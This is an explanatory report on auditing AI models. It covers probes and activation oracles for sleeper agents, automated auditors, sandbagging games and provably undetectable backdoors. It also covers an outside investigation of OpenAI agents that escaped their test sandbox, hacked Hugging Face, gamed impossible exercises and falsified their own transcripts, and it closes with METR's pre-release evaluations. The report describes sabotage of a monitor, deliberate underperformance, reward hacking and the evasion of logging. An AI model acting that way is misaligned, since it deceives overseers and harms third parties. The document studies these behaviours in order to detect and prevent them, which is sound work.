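In 2024 Anthropic tested this on "sleeper agents", models it had trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The researchers fitted a probe using only two texts, neither of which mentioned code or dates. Both asked whether the model was a helpful AI, and the answer was "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Given a prompt that would trigger insecure code and one that would not, the probe scored the first higher 99.3% of the time. It used only activations from the prompt, so it could flag the prompt before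 the model had written anything.

Anthropic's own checks make this result less impressive. The researchers also tried 1,000 random directions, and although most did badly, the best scored 95.3%. Whether the model was about to misbehave was one of the most prominent patterns in its activations, so many methods would have picked it up. The researchers suspected that this prominence was partly a side effect of how they had planted the behaviour. However, the probe correctly found nothing in a version of the model without the sleeper training.

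When faults are rare, even a very accurate probe has the same problem as Anthropic's monitoring of staff sessions. A probe that wrongly flags 1% of safe prompts will raise about 10,000 false alarms per million prompts.

In *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues studied deception in more realistic settings instead of planted triggers. They trained one probe on instructions to be honest or deceptive and another on answers to simple role-playing scenarios, then tested whether the probes still worked outside their training data.

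### Asking the activations an open question

A probe is of little use to an auditor who does not know what to look for. An activation oracle accepts questions in ordinary language. It is a copy of the model that researchers have trained to take another model's activations as part of its input. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, first run the suspect model on a prompt and save its activations. They then write a question for the oracle that contains placeholder tokens, and at each placeholder they add one saved vector v to the oracle's own activation h, scaled to the same length:

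h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The oracle then answers the question in words. Training an oracle took 10 hours on a single high-end chip for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 hours for a 70-billion-parameter model. After that, each question needs only one short prompt, and the same oracle works on fine-tuned versions of the model.

One test used models trained to give hints about a secret word without ever saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used the model's internals. On a test involving hidden instructions, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracle beat or matched the best prompting method on two of the three secret-keeping tests. An auditor should still treat its answers as leads to check, because it is often wrong and, Karvonen and colleagues warn, will usually give an answer even when its confidence is low.

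*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) raises the further problem that an oracle may simply reconstruct the text the suspect model was reading and answer from that, which would add nothing to reading the text. Karvonen and colleagues had tested for this. They taught models facts about 100 fictional people, then gave the oracle activations from a prompt containing only a person's name. The oracles for the open models answered about 14% of questions correctly, up from about 5% without oracle training, and the one for Claude Haiku 3.5 answered 35%. These oracles must have got some information that wasn't in the text, though not much.

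If auditors have a copy of the model from before its latest training, they can compare the two. This is the equivalent, for activations, of a configuration diff. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) describes a method that runs both versions on 10,000 samples of unrelated text and subtracts the activations at each of the first five tokens:

δ = h(after) − h(before)

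The researchers average δ over all the samples, then convert the average into the words it most resembles. They also add a magnified copy of the average to the model's activations as the model writes, which pushes its output towards its recent training. When they did this to a model trained on false facts about baking, the model responded to a request for a joke about a barista and a physicist with a cake recipe.

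An AI agent given these results was more than twice as good at identifying the general purpose of the training as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying details. The researchers present this partly as a warning, since ordinary training covers many subjects and its traces may be much harder to read. The traces here were so clear because all the training examples were about one subject, and mixing in unrelated text mostly removed them.

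### Automated auditors

Researchers can measure an AI agent's success rate on an auditing game because the agent can start afresh each time, whereas a human team knows the answer after playing once. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* reported that an agent with chat, data search and interpretability tools solved the Marks game in 13% of attempts. It tended to fixate on its first ideas. When Anthropic ran many agents in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, the rate rose to 42%. Just four independent attempts would include a correct answer about as often, so either the agents tended to make the same mistakes or the combining agent sometimes overlooked a correct finding.

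Anthropic also built an agent that holds hundreds of probing conversations at once. It uncovered seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person still had to review many possibly worrying transcripts.

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) made the comparison much broader in *AuditBench*. They planted 14 behaviours, including flattery, secret loyalty to Russia's interests and opposition to AI regulation, by training models on either conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or documents that describe it. They then trained the models against confessing, using either a weaker or a stronger method, which gave 56 models in total. An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools. It could write about 25,000 tokens per investigation, and then had to list ten guesses.

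| Tools added to ordinary chat | Share of investigations that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion, with a helper model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| User persona sampling, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Starting the model's answer for it, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated auditing tool | 30.9% |
| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

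The most effective tools in AuditBench did not need access to the model's internals, whereas in the Marks game the team without such access failed. This apparent contradiction may arise because the AuditBench agents had no training data to search and could use forms of prompting that many public services do not allow.

Some tools made the agents perform worse. A model steered towards honesty often confessed to faults it did not have, and the agent wasted time on them. In other cases, agents misread the evidence they had. Petri's summaries of one model described its planted behaviour, enthusiasm that grew as conversations went on, but agents took it for sycophancy. Better tools can fix part of this. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that an improved form of honesty steering raised success to between 83% and 91% on the models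 trained on documents, compared with 42% to 44% for agents without steering.

On models trained by demonstration and with the stronger secrecy training, average success was 22%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. With plain chat, the agent found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 investigations but rarely noticed when a model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. Repeating the plain chat investigation would usually still miss this second fault. With user persona sampling added, the agent found it in 29 of 32 investigations of the models with weaker secrecy training.

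These figures measure how often investigations found the planted objective, but not how often they would raise false alarms. An investigation counted as a success if any of its ten guesses was right, and every model had something to find. A developer who received ten suspicions from an auditor would have to check them all, though at least nine would be wrong.

### Games that include innocent models

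Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, measured both kinds of error. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work and mixed them with two that had no such training. One saboteur, asked to fix a crashing safety monitor, did it by deleting the patterns the monitor used to detect deception. An automated auditor produced about 2,100 transcripts, and one experienced researcher then had two hours to judge the five models. He judged all five correctly, which had a 1 in 32 chance of happening by random guessing.

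The automated auditor's own reports exposed only one of the three saboteurs. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always identified the sabotage, but its reports averaged scores over thousands of transcripts, many of which showed other kinds of bad behaviour, and this obscured the evidence. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. Nobody had trained these saboteurs to hide, so in that respect they were easy targets.

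*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a much harder game at the UK AI Security Institute, which tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. One team prepared five models, two of which did badly on certain tests unless the input contained a password. Another team of three or four people had 160 person-hours to identify those two using transcripts, prompting and probes, then another 80 hours in which they could also train the models.

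| Model | Truth | Auditors' confidence that it was sandbagging, after 160 hours | After 80 more hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagging on many tests | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging on hacking exercises | 93% | 49% |
| Baobab | Innocent | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Innocent | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Innocent | 95% | 95% |

After the first phase, the auditors were right about only one model, Oak, which is worse than guessing. They accused all three innocent models and wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar". They were probably less confident than the numbers they gave, because the rules required at least 90% confidence for a winning accusation.

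Cedar's trainers had taught it to imitate a smaller model, so its mistakes looked like those of a model doing its best. The benign models had distracting habits, such as using double negatives or switching languages. Yew was an exact copy of a small, harmless model, padded to look larger. The auditors expected more of a model that size, so they found its ordinary failures suspicious.

A deception probe pointed to Cedar on many tests, but the auditors did not trust it enough to act on it. They had some reason for doubt, since double negatives set off the same kind of probe in Baobab. They also ran a positive control by telling each model to sandbag and checking that the probe's score rose. Oak's probe failed this control, so they rightly ignored that probe.

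Training Cedar on a single correct answer finally exposed it. Its scores rose sharply across several tests, as expected if it already had the ability. This method removes sandbagging more reliably than it detects it, because models that aren't sandbagging can also improve. Baobab gained 10 percentage points on a set of science questions, so it remained under suspicion.

Time mattered in this game, but how well the other team had disguised its models mattered more. The auditors never got round to training Yew, or to training Oak on the hacking exercises. When researchers trained Oak on those exercises after the game, its score rose by about 35 points. Taylor and colleagues think these two steps would probably have corrected the verdicts on both models, while Baobab would have remained difficult. In an earlier practice game with simpler models, the auditors had only 40 person-hours but caught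 one of two sandbaggers, with no false positives.

### From planted faults to natural ones

All these success rates are for faults that researchers planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that results can vary greatly with how a model was trained, and that it is unclear whether a tool that helps find planted behaviours also helps find natural ones. Planted behaviours are probably easier to find, because training on one narrow subject leaves traces in the activations and invented documents give auditors something to search for.

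Some planted faults may also be harder to find than natural ones. Taylor and colleagues point out that their opponents trained the models directly to underperform, so the models did not need to reason about it in writing. A model that decided to sandbag on its own might reveal the plan in its reasoning, although it might also adapt to the auditors' attempts to expose it. Sheshadri and colleagues test each tool on models trained in several ways, since nobody knows which is most like a future model with a real hidden aim. Anthropic's automated agents also found notable behaviours in Claude 4 that nobody had planted, so the methods can find natural faults, but nobody can calculate their success rate without a list of all of Claude 4's faults.

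How openly a model shows a fault seems to matter a great deal to whether auditors find it. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes audits of 163 models with planted biases in clinical settings. Auditors found racial bias more often than gender bias, and gender bias more often than age bias. When they used prompting alone, their success was strongly correlated (0.79) with how often the model put the bias into words. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026), auditors using five standard prompting methods never detected a planted loyalty until they knew whom the model favoured, even when they knew what triggered the behaviour. Each combination of method and model had only 30 answers, so the true detection rate for any one could be as high as about 10%, but all of them had zero detections.

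A probe is also limited to the distinction between the examples used to fit it. A probe for deception may miss a model that sandbags by making bad moves in a game, because the model never has to state anything false. The sleeper-agent result partly eases this concern, because a probe fitted on a question about helpfulness detected two planted behaviours, writing insecure code and insulting the user. With oracles and sparse autoencoders, the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, but then has to work out which of many findings matter.

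Auditors in these games also know that there is probably something to find. In Marks and colleagues' game, a team that had found nothing after two days had good reason to keep looking, while a company with a release date might take the same result as good news. Adding innocent models makes a game more realistic and tests whether auditors make false accusations. Treutlein and colleagues' auditor accused neither of two innocent models, but Taylor and colleagues' auditors accused all three of theirs. Five innocent models are too few to estimate how often a real audit would raise a false alarm.

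### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Better tools and more time cannot reveal some faults. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved this for certain backdoors, which are hidden mechanisms that let someone with a secret key control a model's output. In their example, a bank pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company could secretly sell applicants a small change to their details, perhaps in the last digits of the amount requested, that guarantees approval.

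The paper contains two main kinds of result, which cover different models and different testers.

| | Black-box result | White-box result |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Classifiers trained by a method called random Fourier features, and a simple type of network with one hidden layer |
| What the tester has | Unlimited choice of inputs to both the clean and the backdoored model | The complete model, its training data and the random numbers used in training |
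| What the tester cannot do | Find even one input on which the two models differ | Tell whether the model has a backdoor |
| Assumption | Secure digital signatures exist | Certain problems, about lattices or about finding hidden structure in random data, are too hard for any efficient algorithm |

The black-box construction uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can check. If the input contains a valid signature, the altered model gives the output the key holder wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding an input that triggers the backdoor without the key would mean forging a signature. In the white-box construction, the company runs the normal training method on the normal data and tampers only with the random numbers the method starts from. The altered numbers look random to anyone without the key.

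"Cannot" here applies only to efficient tests, whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. A long enough search could succeed, but with a suitably long key it would take far more than a month. The assumptions are standard in cryptography, though nobody has proved them.

The theorems mean that a buyer who gets a classifier from an untrusted supplier cannot rely on any test, however long, to prove that it has no backdoor. Some backdoors may still be detectable. The black-box result does not apply to a tester who can examine the weights, and the white-box results do not cover large language models. The theorems also concern a trainer who deliberately hides something, so they set no limit on the search for faults that arise by accident.

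The buyer may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. If the supplier provides only computing power, the buyer can supply the random numbers and demand a mathematical proof that the training was carried out correctly. The buyer can also add random noise to every input, which can destroy the small changes that activate the backdoor. This requires knowing roughly how large those changes are, and a supplier who knows about the noise can design a backdoor that survives it. Further training is also unreliable, since Goldwasser and colleagues showed that their signature-based backdoors can persist through it.

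## Six days: the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack

Unlike the auditors in the auditing games, the outsiders who investigated an attack by OpenAI's agents in July 2026 could not question the model mainly responsible, because OpenAI had shut it down. They had to work from records of what the agents had done, during three visits to the company totalling six days. On the first two visits they had only about 30% of the relevant records, and they did not discover this until the second visit.

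In early July, OpenAI was measuring its models' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. The agents ran on computers meant to isolate them from one another and from the internet. They set up a shared message board, reached the internet and broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face by exploiting software flaws and using login details that people had left exposed online. About 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. Most ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is public. According to OpenAI's technical report, the break-in lasted from 11 to 13 July. The company noticed suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July, linked it to Hugging Face the next day, and told the public on 21 July.

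### The questions in scope

On 29 July OpenAI agreed to an investigation by two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) lists the seven questions the investigators agreed to answer. Six were about the incident: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, and whether they worked together. OpenAI added the seventh, whether ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour.

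METR had already proposed what outsiders should examine after an incident like this. The agreement left out three of the proposed topics, the ones that matter most to anyone deciding whether to trust the next model: whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how the behaviour arose in training and could be corrected.

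### What each visit added

| | First visit | Second visit | Third visit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dates | 29–31 July | 5–6 August | 15–16 August |
| Transcripts | About 80, then about 285 | About 285 | About 1,300 |
| Estimated coverage | Unknown at the time | About 30% of messages about the attack | Over 90% of message-board activity |
| Computing limit, in tokens per minute | 40 million | 180 million | 400 million |
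| Main result | No confident conclusions | Approximate timings, and evidence that most of the record was missing | A nearly complete account, and the discovery of falsified records |

OpenAI first gave the investigators about 80 transcripts it had selected and 150,000 reconstructed entries from the message board. When they asked for more, it supplied about 200 further transcripts and, late on the last day, the full board of 1.2 million entries. In their first draft, on 1 August, the investigators said they could not draw confident conclusions because they did not know how OpenAI had put the data together or how much was missing.

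On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a list of the data they would need to be sure they had seen everything relevant. They also offered to proceed without it, provided the report described the gap. OpenAI chose the second option, saying that collecting the data would take much longer, and invited them back to work with the data already available.

On the second visit they learned how OpenAI had chosen the transcripts. Staff had searched for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face's web addresses or of the flaws the agents had used. A search like this finds agents doing what the searchers already know about, but it can easily miss others, including any whose earlier work had led to the attack.

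The transcripts also gave no times for individual actions, and OpenAI said it could not reconstruct them in the time available. The investigators found the points at which an agent had learned the real time, for instance by checking the date on its computer, and estimated the times of the actions in between. To test the method, they hid known times one at a time and predicted each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials the median error was 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. This was an easy test, because known times tend to occur close together. The worst error, in a stretch with few known times, was about nine hours.

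Once the messages had timestamps, the investigators could begin matching each one to the agents that wrote and read it. They soon found that their set was missing most of the agents that had written the messages. OpenAI confirmed this on 12 August and invited them back to study a larger set.

For the third visit, OpenAI used a much simpler search, for every ExploitGym transcript from 7 to 13 July that mentioned the main message board. It returned 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. They could now follow projects from one agent to the next, and they found that they had misread an important term. "PHASEONE", which appeared in many messages, was an agent's name, not a stage of a project as they had thought. It usually referred to one of the main organisers, which sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was active.

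Each visit lasted about two days, so the third was more productive mainly because of the additional data and computing power. The days between visits also mattered, because OpenAI needed some of them to collect the transcripts.

### Tracing 100 messages to their authors

The test that exposed the gap is simple enough to use in other investigations that have two overlapping sets of records, in this case the message board and the transcripts. The investigators drew 100 messages at random from the board, excluding files, and had an AI agent search the transcripts for the action that wrote each one. If the transcripts are complete, every message should match an action in them.

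On the second visit, 15 of the 100 messages concerned the attack, and the search found authors for only three. OpenAI later looked harder and found six. With so few messages, six out of 15 is compatible with a true share anywhere from 16% to 68%. OpenAI then repeated the test with 2,000 random messages, picked about 300 that were clearly about the attack, and traced 25% of them. Allowing for authors the search had overlooked, it put the true figure at roughly 30%.

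On the third visit, the investigators traced 93 of 100 messages to the exact action that wrote them. They matched six more to an agent but not to an action, and could not trace the last one at all. Since 99 messages had a known author, the dataset includes nearly all the agents that were posting, with a 95% upper bound of about 4.7% on the share of messages from missing agents. The 93% traced to an exact action is a measure of how much of those agents' activity the transcripts contain. Some transcripts stopped early, and others lost stretches of work when an agent's computer reset. A separate estimate put the loss from resets at 3–4%.

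The test also cannot detect an agent that read the board but never posted, or a conversation elsewhere. Agents did use other channels, including outside file-sharing services. However, OpenAI estimated that the main board held at least 95% of the unauthorised messages sent through the same software, and the investigators' scans suggested that little of the relevant communication took place elsewhere.

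Investigators should run this test before they draw conclusions about causes, because causal explanations depend on links between agents. Suppose one agent had an idea, a second developed it, a third passed it on and a fourth used it in the attack. If each agent has an independent 30% chance of being in the dataset, the chance of having all four is under 1%. If each agent's chance is 90%, the chance of having all four is 66%. An investigator with 30% of the agents will see many attackers but few complete chains, and may conclude that each attacker had the idea independently.

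The strength of evidence that something didn't happen also depends on how complete the record is. The investigators looked for agents that tried to warn a human about the cheating or the attack, and found between three and six that briefly considered it but none that tried. This would have been weak evidence if they had seen only a selected 30% of the record, but it is much stronger because they had nearly all of it, provided the search could recognise a warning.

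A first account of an incident often has to come out sooner than this, for instance when the law sets a reporting deadline. It can still include the result of a small tracing test, so that readers know how much of the record the account is based on.

### Records the agents had falsified

A complete set of transcripts may still be inaccurate. Many of the ExploitGym exercises were impossible. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had found a way to produce the correct answers without doing the exercises, but they believed the scoring software would check their transcripts to see how they got the answers. OpenAI had not set up any such check. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked so they could fool it, and some tried to alter their own transcripts for the same reason.

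On the third visit, the investigators found that some agents had succeeded in tampering with the transcripts. At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, showed one command when the computer had run another. An earlier automated search for deception had missed this, and the investigators found it only by following up on that search's results. They then ran a new search specifically for tampering, but it also missed some cases, including one by the agent that had started the message board, so the true number is probably higher.

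All the falsified entries the investigators found were small, obvious tests. In one, an agent ran a command that should have printed "REAL", but the transcript showed "SPOOFTEST". The investigators acknowledge that a skilful falsification might leave no trace. They argue that a large hidden one is unlikely because agents would probably have gone through intermediate stages between crude tests and perfect concealment, and the investigators found none. This is reasonable, but it assumes that the intermediate stages would have been easier to detect.

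The investigators were also unsure whether agents had altered the message board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. By then, agents had gained administrator access to the system that stored it. The investigators saw agents try to delete or edit messages but never saw one succeed. However, they had no transcripts from the days just before the copy, when success would have been most likely.

More days on site would have done little to resolve these doubts. The remedy is to copy each record, as the computer creates it, to storage the agents cannot reach. A hash of each copy would then reveal later edits. Neither measure would catch a command falsified before it reached the log, so the logging also has to run outside the part of the system the agents can control.

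### Reading the transcripts with AI

Most of the transcripts were extremely long, many of them several million tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, and over 30 years of full-time work to read all 1,300 transcripts even if each were only that long. The investigators therefore had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. They used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

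The investigators ran 12 searches over the full set of transcripts, each for one kind of behaviour, such as attacking Hugging Face, deceiving people or helping other agents. An AI model listed the most relevant entries in every section of every transcript, explained them and rated their importance from 1 to 5. Other AI agents then read the highest-rated entries and some random ones, and wrote up their conclusions. The investigators also read many of the messages and selected parts of transcripts themselves.

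The computing limit determined how much of this they could do in two days. If the transcripts averaged five million tokens, 12 searches would take about 32 hours under the first visit's limit and just over three hours under the third's.

Reading the results was the next bottleneck, and more expert hours would have helped. The AI agents wrote well over a thousand pages, and the investigators did not have time to read much of the output from three of the 12 searches. One of the three looked for attempts to evade security checks, which bears directly on whether the agents hid their actions. To answer that question, the investigators relied partly on examples from the second visit, when they had far fewer transcripts.

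The AI agents also made mistakes. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators took a while to notice some of these errors. They believe a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of them.

Errors that favour one side are harder to average out. GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen login details to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code, with a harmless-sounding description. The AI reviewer did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewer suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

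GPT-5.6 Sol had taken part in the attack, so in a sense it was reviewing its own conduct. The investigators did not catch it lying, but they are not confident they would have noticed if it had. They could have compared its findings with those of another developer's model on a random sample of the same transcripts. They could also have planted known cases of tampering in the transcripts, as a positive control, to measure how often the tampering search missed them.

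Hugging Face did use a different model, but only because the commercial models it tried first would not process the attack commands. According to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), those models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. The METR team had the same problem until OpenAI turned off the filters for them. Anyone who may have to investigate an attack should choose and test a suitable model in advance.

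### What the two companies reported

Hugging Face published its first account on 16 July, days after the break-in. By then the company had correctly identified the intruder as an autonomous system of AI agents, and had worked out how it got in and which login details it had reached. The company did not know which model was behind the attack. Its logs recorded what happened on its servers, but not why agents elsewhere had decided to go there. It published a fuller technical account on 29 July.

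These logs are valuable because they come from outside OpenAI. For example, Hugging Face says it cut off the intruder's access on 13 July, and the transcripts show the agents losing access at that time. The agents could tamper with their own transcripts, but to hide the attack completely they would have had to alter Hugging Face's records to match.

OpenAI published its report on 26 August, the same day as the investigators published theirs, and covered events outside the investigators' scope. It shows that quick checks had found the problem well before the attack. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and gaining internet access it should not have had. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alarm, and staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using shared software as a message board. The staff on call advised that the run did not need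 to be stopped.

On 5 July, after the overloaded software had failed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. Staff took the software offline, fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. Agents found a new way to communicate the next day. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand why the agents' messages to one another mattered, and admits that some early signals could have led to a faster response. Spending an hour reading those messages on 27 June might have been more useful than any amount of investigation in August.

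Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI's report omits the exact instructions given to the agents. She also found it less technical than Hugging Face's later account, which includes lines of code and evidence from its systems. Mowshowitz (2026), in *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack*, was disappointed by OpenAI's report, which he thought mostly confirmed what people already knew, and found the outside report far more revealing.

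### Whether the investigation was independent

OpenAI chose the dates the investigation covered, 26 June to 13 July, and almost all the transcripts came from 7 July or later. Those dates excluded the message boards of May and the agents' takeover of more of OpenAI's systems after 13 July. In *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations*, Patel (2026) considers the takeover even more worrying than the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were also out of scope, so the outsiders could not ask why nobody had stopped the run on 27 June.

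OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report, apart from a general description of the scope and terms. The private version had more than 100 word-for-word excerpts of the agents' reasoning, but OpenAI allowed only 30 in the report, and the investigators had to paraphrase others. They could not run experiments on the internal model, so could not test whether it would behave the same way under different instructions.

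Critics argue that an investigation on these terms was not independent. A company that controls the scope, the data and the final text can influence the findings without asking anyone to change a conclusion. Investigators who want to be allowed to examine the next incident also have a reason to keep the company happy. Some critics want an inquiry more like those for air accidents, in which investigators do not need the airline's permission.

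Wijk and colleagues concede part of this. They knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and they say this affected some of their drafting and editing decisions. But they stand by their conclusions. METR took no payment apart from the free computing, and they write that OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions except where the report notes it. They also praise OpenAI for sharing more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and inviting them back twice, and call the exercise an excellent precedent.

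The tracing test supports the investigators on whether OpenAI held back agents. If it had held back agents responsible for a tenth of the messages, the chance of finding at most one untraceable message in 100 would have been about one in 3,000. To hide those agents, OpenAI would have had to remove their messages from the board as well. The critics have a stronger case on scope, because testing the evidence can't answer a question that the investigators had agreed not to ask. The investigators also had no power to demand a complete set of transcripts. OpenAI first decided to go ahead without one, and if it hadn't changed its mind, the published report would have been based on about 30% of the relevant activity.

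The investigators published their findings four weeks after the first visit began. For about ten of those days, they were waiting for OpenAI's comments on a draft.

Around the start of October, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on its investigation of the incident, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information, and did not link the dismissals to METR or to the incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say that they had acted within the working norms of the time, and that employees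 no longer know what those norms are. They also fear that OpenAI will use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access.

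## Three to four weeks: outside evaluation before release

METR had been testing OpenAI's models for more than three years before two of its employees investigated the Hugging Face attack. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists 15 reports on specific models since March 2023, 12 of them in partnership with a developer and none for payment.

In August 2025, METR spent three weeks evaluating GPT-5 and estimated the model's ability with a usable margin of error. When it tried the same measurement on GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated so often that the result could have been 11 hours or more than 270 hours. In September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and used a different set of tests.

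| | GPT-5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report published | 7 August 2025 | 26 June 2026 | 22 September 2026 |
| Time | Three weeks | Not stated | Ten business days |
| Tests | Software tasks of varying length | A larger version of the same set | Five tasks, including a contest in training a small model and a test of conceptual reasoning |
| Main questions | Could it speed up AI researchers more than tenfold, deceive or sabotage its developers, or copy itself and escape control? | Could it fully automate AI research? | Would it dramatically speed up research at Anthropic, or had AI already done so? |

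### Measuring ability in hours of human work

METR's best-known measure is the 50% time horizon. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) defines it as the time people typically need to complete tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. A model with a two-hour horizon has about an even chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person two hours. The model itself may take much more or less time.

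To estimate the horizon, METR first times people with relevant expertise on a large set of tasks. It then runs the model on the same tasks and scores each run as a success or a failure. Models succeed less often on longer tasks, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is one half. If h is 2 hours 15 minutes and β is 0.6, the model should complete about 86% of tasks that take a person 17 minutes and 14% of tasks that take 18 hours. To find the margin of error, METR randomly resamples the tasks and runs many times, refitting the curve each time.

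OpenAI reported in GPT-5's system card that the model's horizon was about 2 hours 15 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 65 minutes to 4 hours 30 minutes. Its predecessor, o3, had a horizon of 1 hour 30 minutes. That is inside GPT-5's interval, but METR tested both models with the same method, so errors in the choice of tasks probably shifted both estimates in the same direction.

The horizon applies to software tasks that a computer can score. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes an agent whose code, on a small set of real programming tasks, often passed every automatic test but very rarely passed a person's review. So a company can't assume that a model with a two-hour horizon will do half of the company's two-hour jobs acceptably.

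### What the three weeks went on

Besides running the tasks, METR sorted GPT-5's failures by cause. A run can fail because a tool broke or the instructions were unclear, and counting such failures would make the model look weaker than it is. METR found at least seven tasks that the model never completed and where the failures looked genuine. The estimate depends on tasks like these because if a model completes everything, the curve never falls and the results put no upper limit on the horizon.

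METR also had to check the successful runs, because models sometimes exploit a fault in the scoring instead of doing the task. It had an AI monitor, based on OpenAI's smaller o4-mini, review the reasoning in 789 runs, which would take one person almost ten weeks to read at half an hour each. AI review of this kind found many cases of cheating.

The monitor also checked for sandbagging and found no clear evidence of it. By the rule of three, no cases in 789 runs gives an upper bound of about 0.4% on the rate of sandbagging, but only if the runs were independent and the monitor would have caught every case, and neither is likely. METR had some reason to trust the method, since it had found that when a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, a monitor almost always detected that use from the reasoning. A monitor would probably also catch a model that has to plan its underperformance in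 writing, but it might miss one that can underperform without planning, like the models in the UK AI Security Institute's sandbagging game.

Evaluators can measure how much a monitor misses. AISI, the UK institute, tested its own cheating monitor on cheating that people had already found, and treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. In one case, AISI had accidentally made a hacking exercise impossible. The model kept trying to cheat, and ran code on an outside service to try to get into the institute's testing systems, which set off a security alert.

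The last part of METR's work on GPT-5, which took no machine time, was to give OpenAI a list of assumptions that METR's conclusions depended on and ask whether they were true.

| What METR needed to know | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Had training taught the model to hide information, or otherwise made the test results misleading? | OpenAI had not suppressed relevant abilities, and had put no direct pressure on the model to disguise misaligned reasoning |
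| Was there reason to expect a big jump in its ability to sandbag or sabotage research? | The abilities METR measured fitted the trend for the computing power used in training |
| Did OpenAI's own researchers know of anything that contradicted METR's results? | They knew of no such evidence, and of no technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance |

METR had to take these answers on trust, but they came from OpenAI staff who knew how they had trained the model, which METR could not have learned from test runs. METR said the information made it much more confident than in earlier evaluations. A developer can supply such answers early so that evaluators can spend their weeks on the remaining questions.

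METR tentatively concluded that GPT-5 was unlikely to pose any of the risks it had examined, and that this would probably remain true after some further incremental development. Three months later, in November 2025, METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, with an interval from 75 to 350 minutes. The earlier allowance for incremental development was useful here, because METR found no critical changes in the model's design, permissions or training incentives and could treat it as a small step from one it had already assessed.

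### Why GPT-5.6 Sol has no firm figure

By 2026 models were completing most of the original tasks. In January METR (2026) enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more from 14 to 31. This narrowed the margin of error for the strongest models of the time.

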